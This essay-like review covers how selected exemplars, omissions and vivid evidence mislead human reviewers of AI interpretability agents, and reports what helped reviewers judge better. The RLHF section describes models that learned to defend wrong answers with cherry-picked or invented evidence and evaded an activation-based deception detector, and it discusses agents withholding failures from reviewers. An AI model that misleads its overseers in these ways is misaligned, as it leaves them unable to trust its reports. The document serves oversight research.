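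Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means a fully rational answer and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely. Across eight rounds, the 74 people who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group. Their expected earnings were also about 39% lower.

Participants varied widely around the average. Of 224 participants in three versions of the task, about a third were close to rational and almost a quarter ignored the hidden numbers almost completely. Many of the others were inconsistent from round to round. If reviewers vary this much, a display of selected examples will mislead some of them much more than others.

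Enke concludes that the hidden numbers often didn't come to mind at all. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the errors, since almost 80% of participants answered correctly when asked directly for the average of draws that were all above or all below 100. In another version, the program chose the hidden numbers at random, which removed the selection problem, and many people still averaged only the numbers they could see.

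Participants had an important advantage over reviewers because they knew the selection rule and could work out how many numbers were missing. Someone who receives five pictures from an agent often knows neither the rule nor how many pictures were left out. But the participants were recruits in a university laboratory, and an expert in interpretability might be more suspicious of a neat set of pictures.

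Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that fund companies advertise their better performers, with median performance ranks between the 79th and 100th percentiles. Despite their experience, financial professionals, like novice investors, treated the advertised returns as representative unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

People also respond too weakly to silence from someone with a motive to hide bad news. In Milgrom's model, a sceptical buyer forces the salesman to disclose everything. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender has private information and decides whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. Senders'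 beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected withholding to work did it more. An agent that could predict its reviewers this well would have the same incentive to withhold, so reviewers can't rely on agents to report their own failures.

Selected evidence can mislead people more when its source is more capable. In an investment game, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024, *Everyday Econometricians*) found strong selection neglect among people who learned from others' results, and the bias increased when those others were more sophisticated. One likely reason is that sophisticated investors avoid more of the bad projects, so the results others see are more flattering. An agent that is better at predicting which images will activate a unit could mislead reviewers in a similar way, since it would request fewer images that fail to activate it.

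### An accurate explanation with the crucial part left out

An explanation can agree with a model almost perfectly and still mislead people about how the model works. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students what information a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

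In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, assigned at random. They had to say whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
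| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds of information | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted information | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance, but the paper's main result, that the misleading explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, is imprecise because the true rate among people who see the actual rules could be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%.

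The misleading explanation worked because other information in the data was correlated with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani describe an extreme case, in which two features always have the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation uses the other, the explanation still matches the model on every prediction.

The researchers chose what to leave out in order to mislead people, and the explanations were sets of rules rather than images. But the students could not detect the omission from the explanation alone, and a reviewer with an agent's description and exemplars is in much the same position. An agent could leave out the same information by accident if it never tested for it.

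### Vivid examples

An agent's exemplars are also vivid, which might make them more persuasive than they deserve to be. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* explains that experiments have found vividness can strengthen persuasion, weaken it or make no difference, although marketers commonly believe that vivid messages persuade better.

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, mostly students. The experiments compared vivid messages with plainer ones, for example a photograph with a scientific diagram or a personal story with statistics. On average, the vivid version shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that a random person who saw the vivid version would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who saw the plain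 one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

The effect may be smaller than this. Without outlying experiments, it fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. Blondé and Girandola describe the findings as unchanged, but both effects shrank by almost half, though they remained statistically significant. They also excluded experiments that reported a non-significant result without enough figures to calculate an effect, which would tend to raise the average. There were some signs in their plots that small studies with weak results were missing, though a formal test fell just short of significance.

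Effects ranged widely, from 0.46 against the vivid version to 2.22 in its favour. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, and when people remembered more of the message. People may also overestimate how persuasive vividness is. In two earlier experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, participants rated the vivid message as more persuasive although it hadn't changed attitudes more.

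These experiments measured persuasion rather than accuracy, and a striking picture of a mask could persuade a reviewer because it is good evidence. Still, the average effect was small and variable, which suggests that plainer exemplars would help reviewers little. Five successes chosen from 40 would probably mislead them almost as much in a plain list as in a row of striking pictures.

### Answers trained for approval

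Training can lead a model to produce persuasive evidence even when nobody asks for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a language model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts people would rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

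The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers ran the question-answering test twice, once with a reward learned from judgements of similar answers and once with a general reward learned from people's preferences between chatbots.

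| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers approved before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | not given here | 18.3 points higher |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved their answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They were also more confident when they approved wrong answers.

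According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. So a model can learn to select evidence because doing so wins approval, even though nobody rewards selection directly. The evaluators had three minutes to judge answers about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the evidence the model gave them. A reviewer who reads an agent's report without its logs relies on the agent in the same way.

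The programming experiment used a less natural reward. The team had no large set of human ratings for programs, so it rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63), but it strongly encouraged the model to satisfy careless checkers. The question-answering result with the general reward is stronger evidence, because that reward came from ordinary chatbot ratings not collected for this purpose.

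The models, versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with about seven billion parameters, were far weaker than current agents and wrote answers and programs rather than interpretability reports. More capable models may give fewer wrong answers but may also defend them better. In 2026, CHIVE's developers saw a related effect with AI readers, when confident but often wrong explanations made the strongest predictors less accurate.

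Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance at detecting misleading answers from their own models. A method that catches planned deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that a model learned through training for approval. Planned deception is also a concern for interpretability, because a 2025 study found that language models can write feature explanations that score well but mislead an automated overseer.

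### What helped people judge better

In the test of the simplest aid, Enke gave 72 people the same task with a hint to pay attention to the draws that the program did not show them. Their neglect averaged 0.30, with a median of 0.10, compared with an average and median of 0.50 for 75 people without the hint. Some people still got it wrong, presumably because they thought of the hidden draws but didn't know how to correct for them. A reminder may also help less when a reviewer doesn't know how many results the agent left out.

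The wording of a warning seems to matter. Koehler and Mercer reduced selection neglect for a large, well-known fund company with a simple cue about the full set of funds behind the advertisement. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) found in seven experiments that the disclosure US regulators require in fund advertisements doesn't work, because investors understood it but still believed that past trends would continue. A general caution that exemplars may be unrepresentative is closer to the regulators' disclosure, while a label such as "5 of the 40 images tested" lets the reviewer see that 35 were left out.

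Lakkaraju and Bastani warned all their participants that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but most of those who saw a misleading explanation still trusted the model. Since there was no unwarned group for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect.

Enke also tested simpler displays, making the numbers easier to average or cutting the draws from six to two, without changing how hard it was to infer a hidden number. Either change lowered neglect by 0.2 to 0.3. People who are busy with calculations apparently pay less attention to what they can't see. This may also be true of a reviewer working through a long technical report, which is a reason to put the number of tests beside the exemplars instead of in an appendix.

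The evidence on whether feedback helps is mixed. In Enke's experiment, people who learned the true answers to six practice tasks later showed as much neglect as people who hadn't practised. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback, which suggests that enough feedback may help. Reviewers could get such feedback by practising on artificial units.

More time might help, but none of these experiments randomly varied how much time people had. In Enke's data, slower participants showed slightly less neglect. If this relationship were causal, a person who ignored the hidden numbers would need about four more minutes per task to become fully rational, while the average task took 48 seconds. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study saw an argument for only one of the two answers, so the study didn't test whether an opposing argument would have protected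 them.

In an earlier version of Enke's experiment, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two other people who had done the same task. They mostly kept their original estimates, even when the others disagreed. A second reviewer may therefore help less than expected if the first doesn't take the disagreement seriously.

The most striking result came from letting people ask their own questions, though this experiment also had the smallest sample. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six law students explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, compared with 88% of those who saw the single misleading explanation. But these students knew what to ask because they already considered race and gender the main concerns.

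The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could also choose their own tests, but they still accepted incorrect programs. They tended to write a few simple tests, and the trained model produced faulty programs that passed them all.
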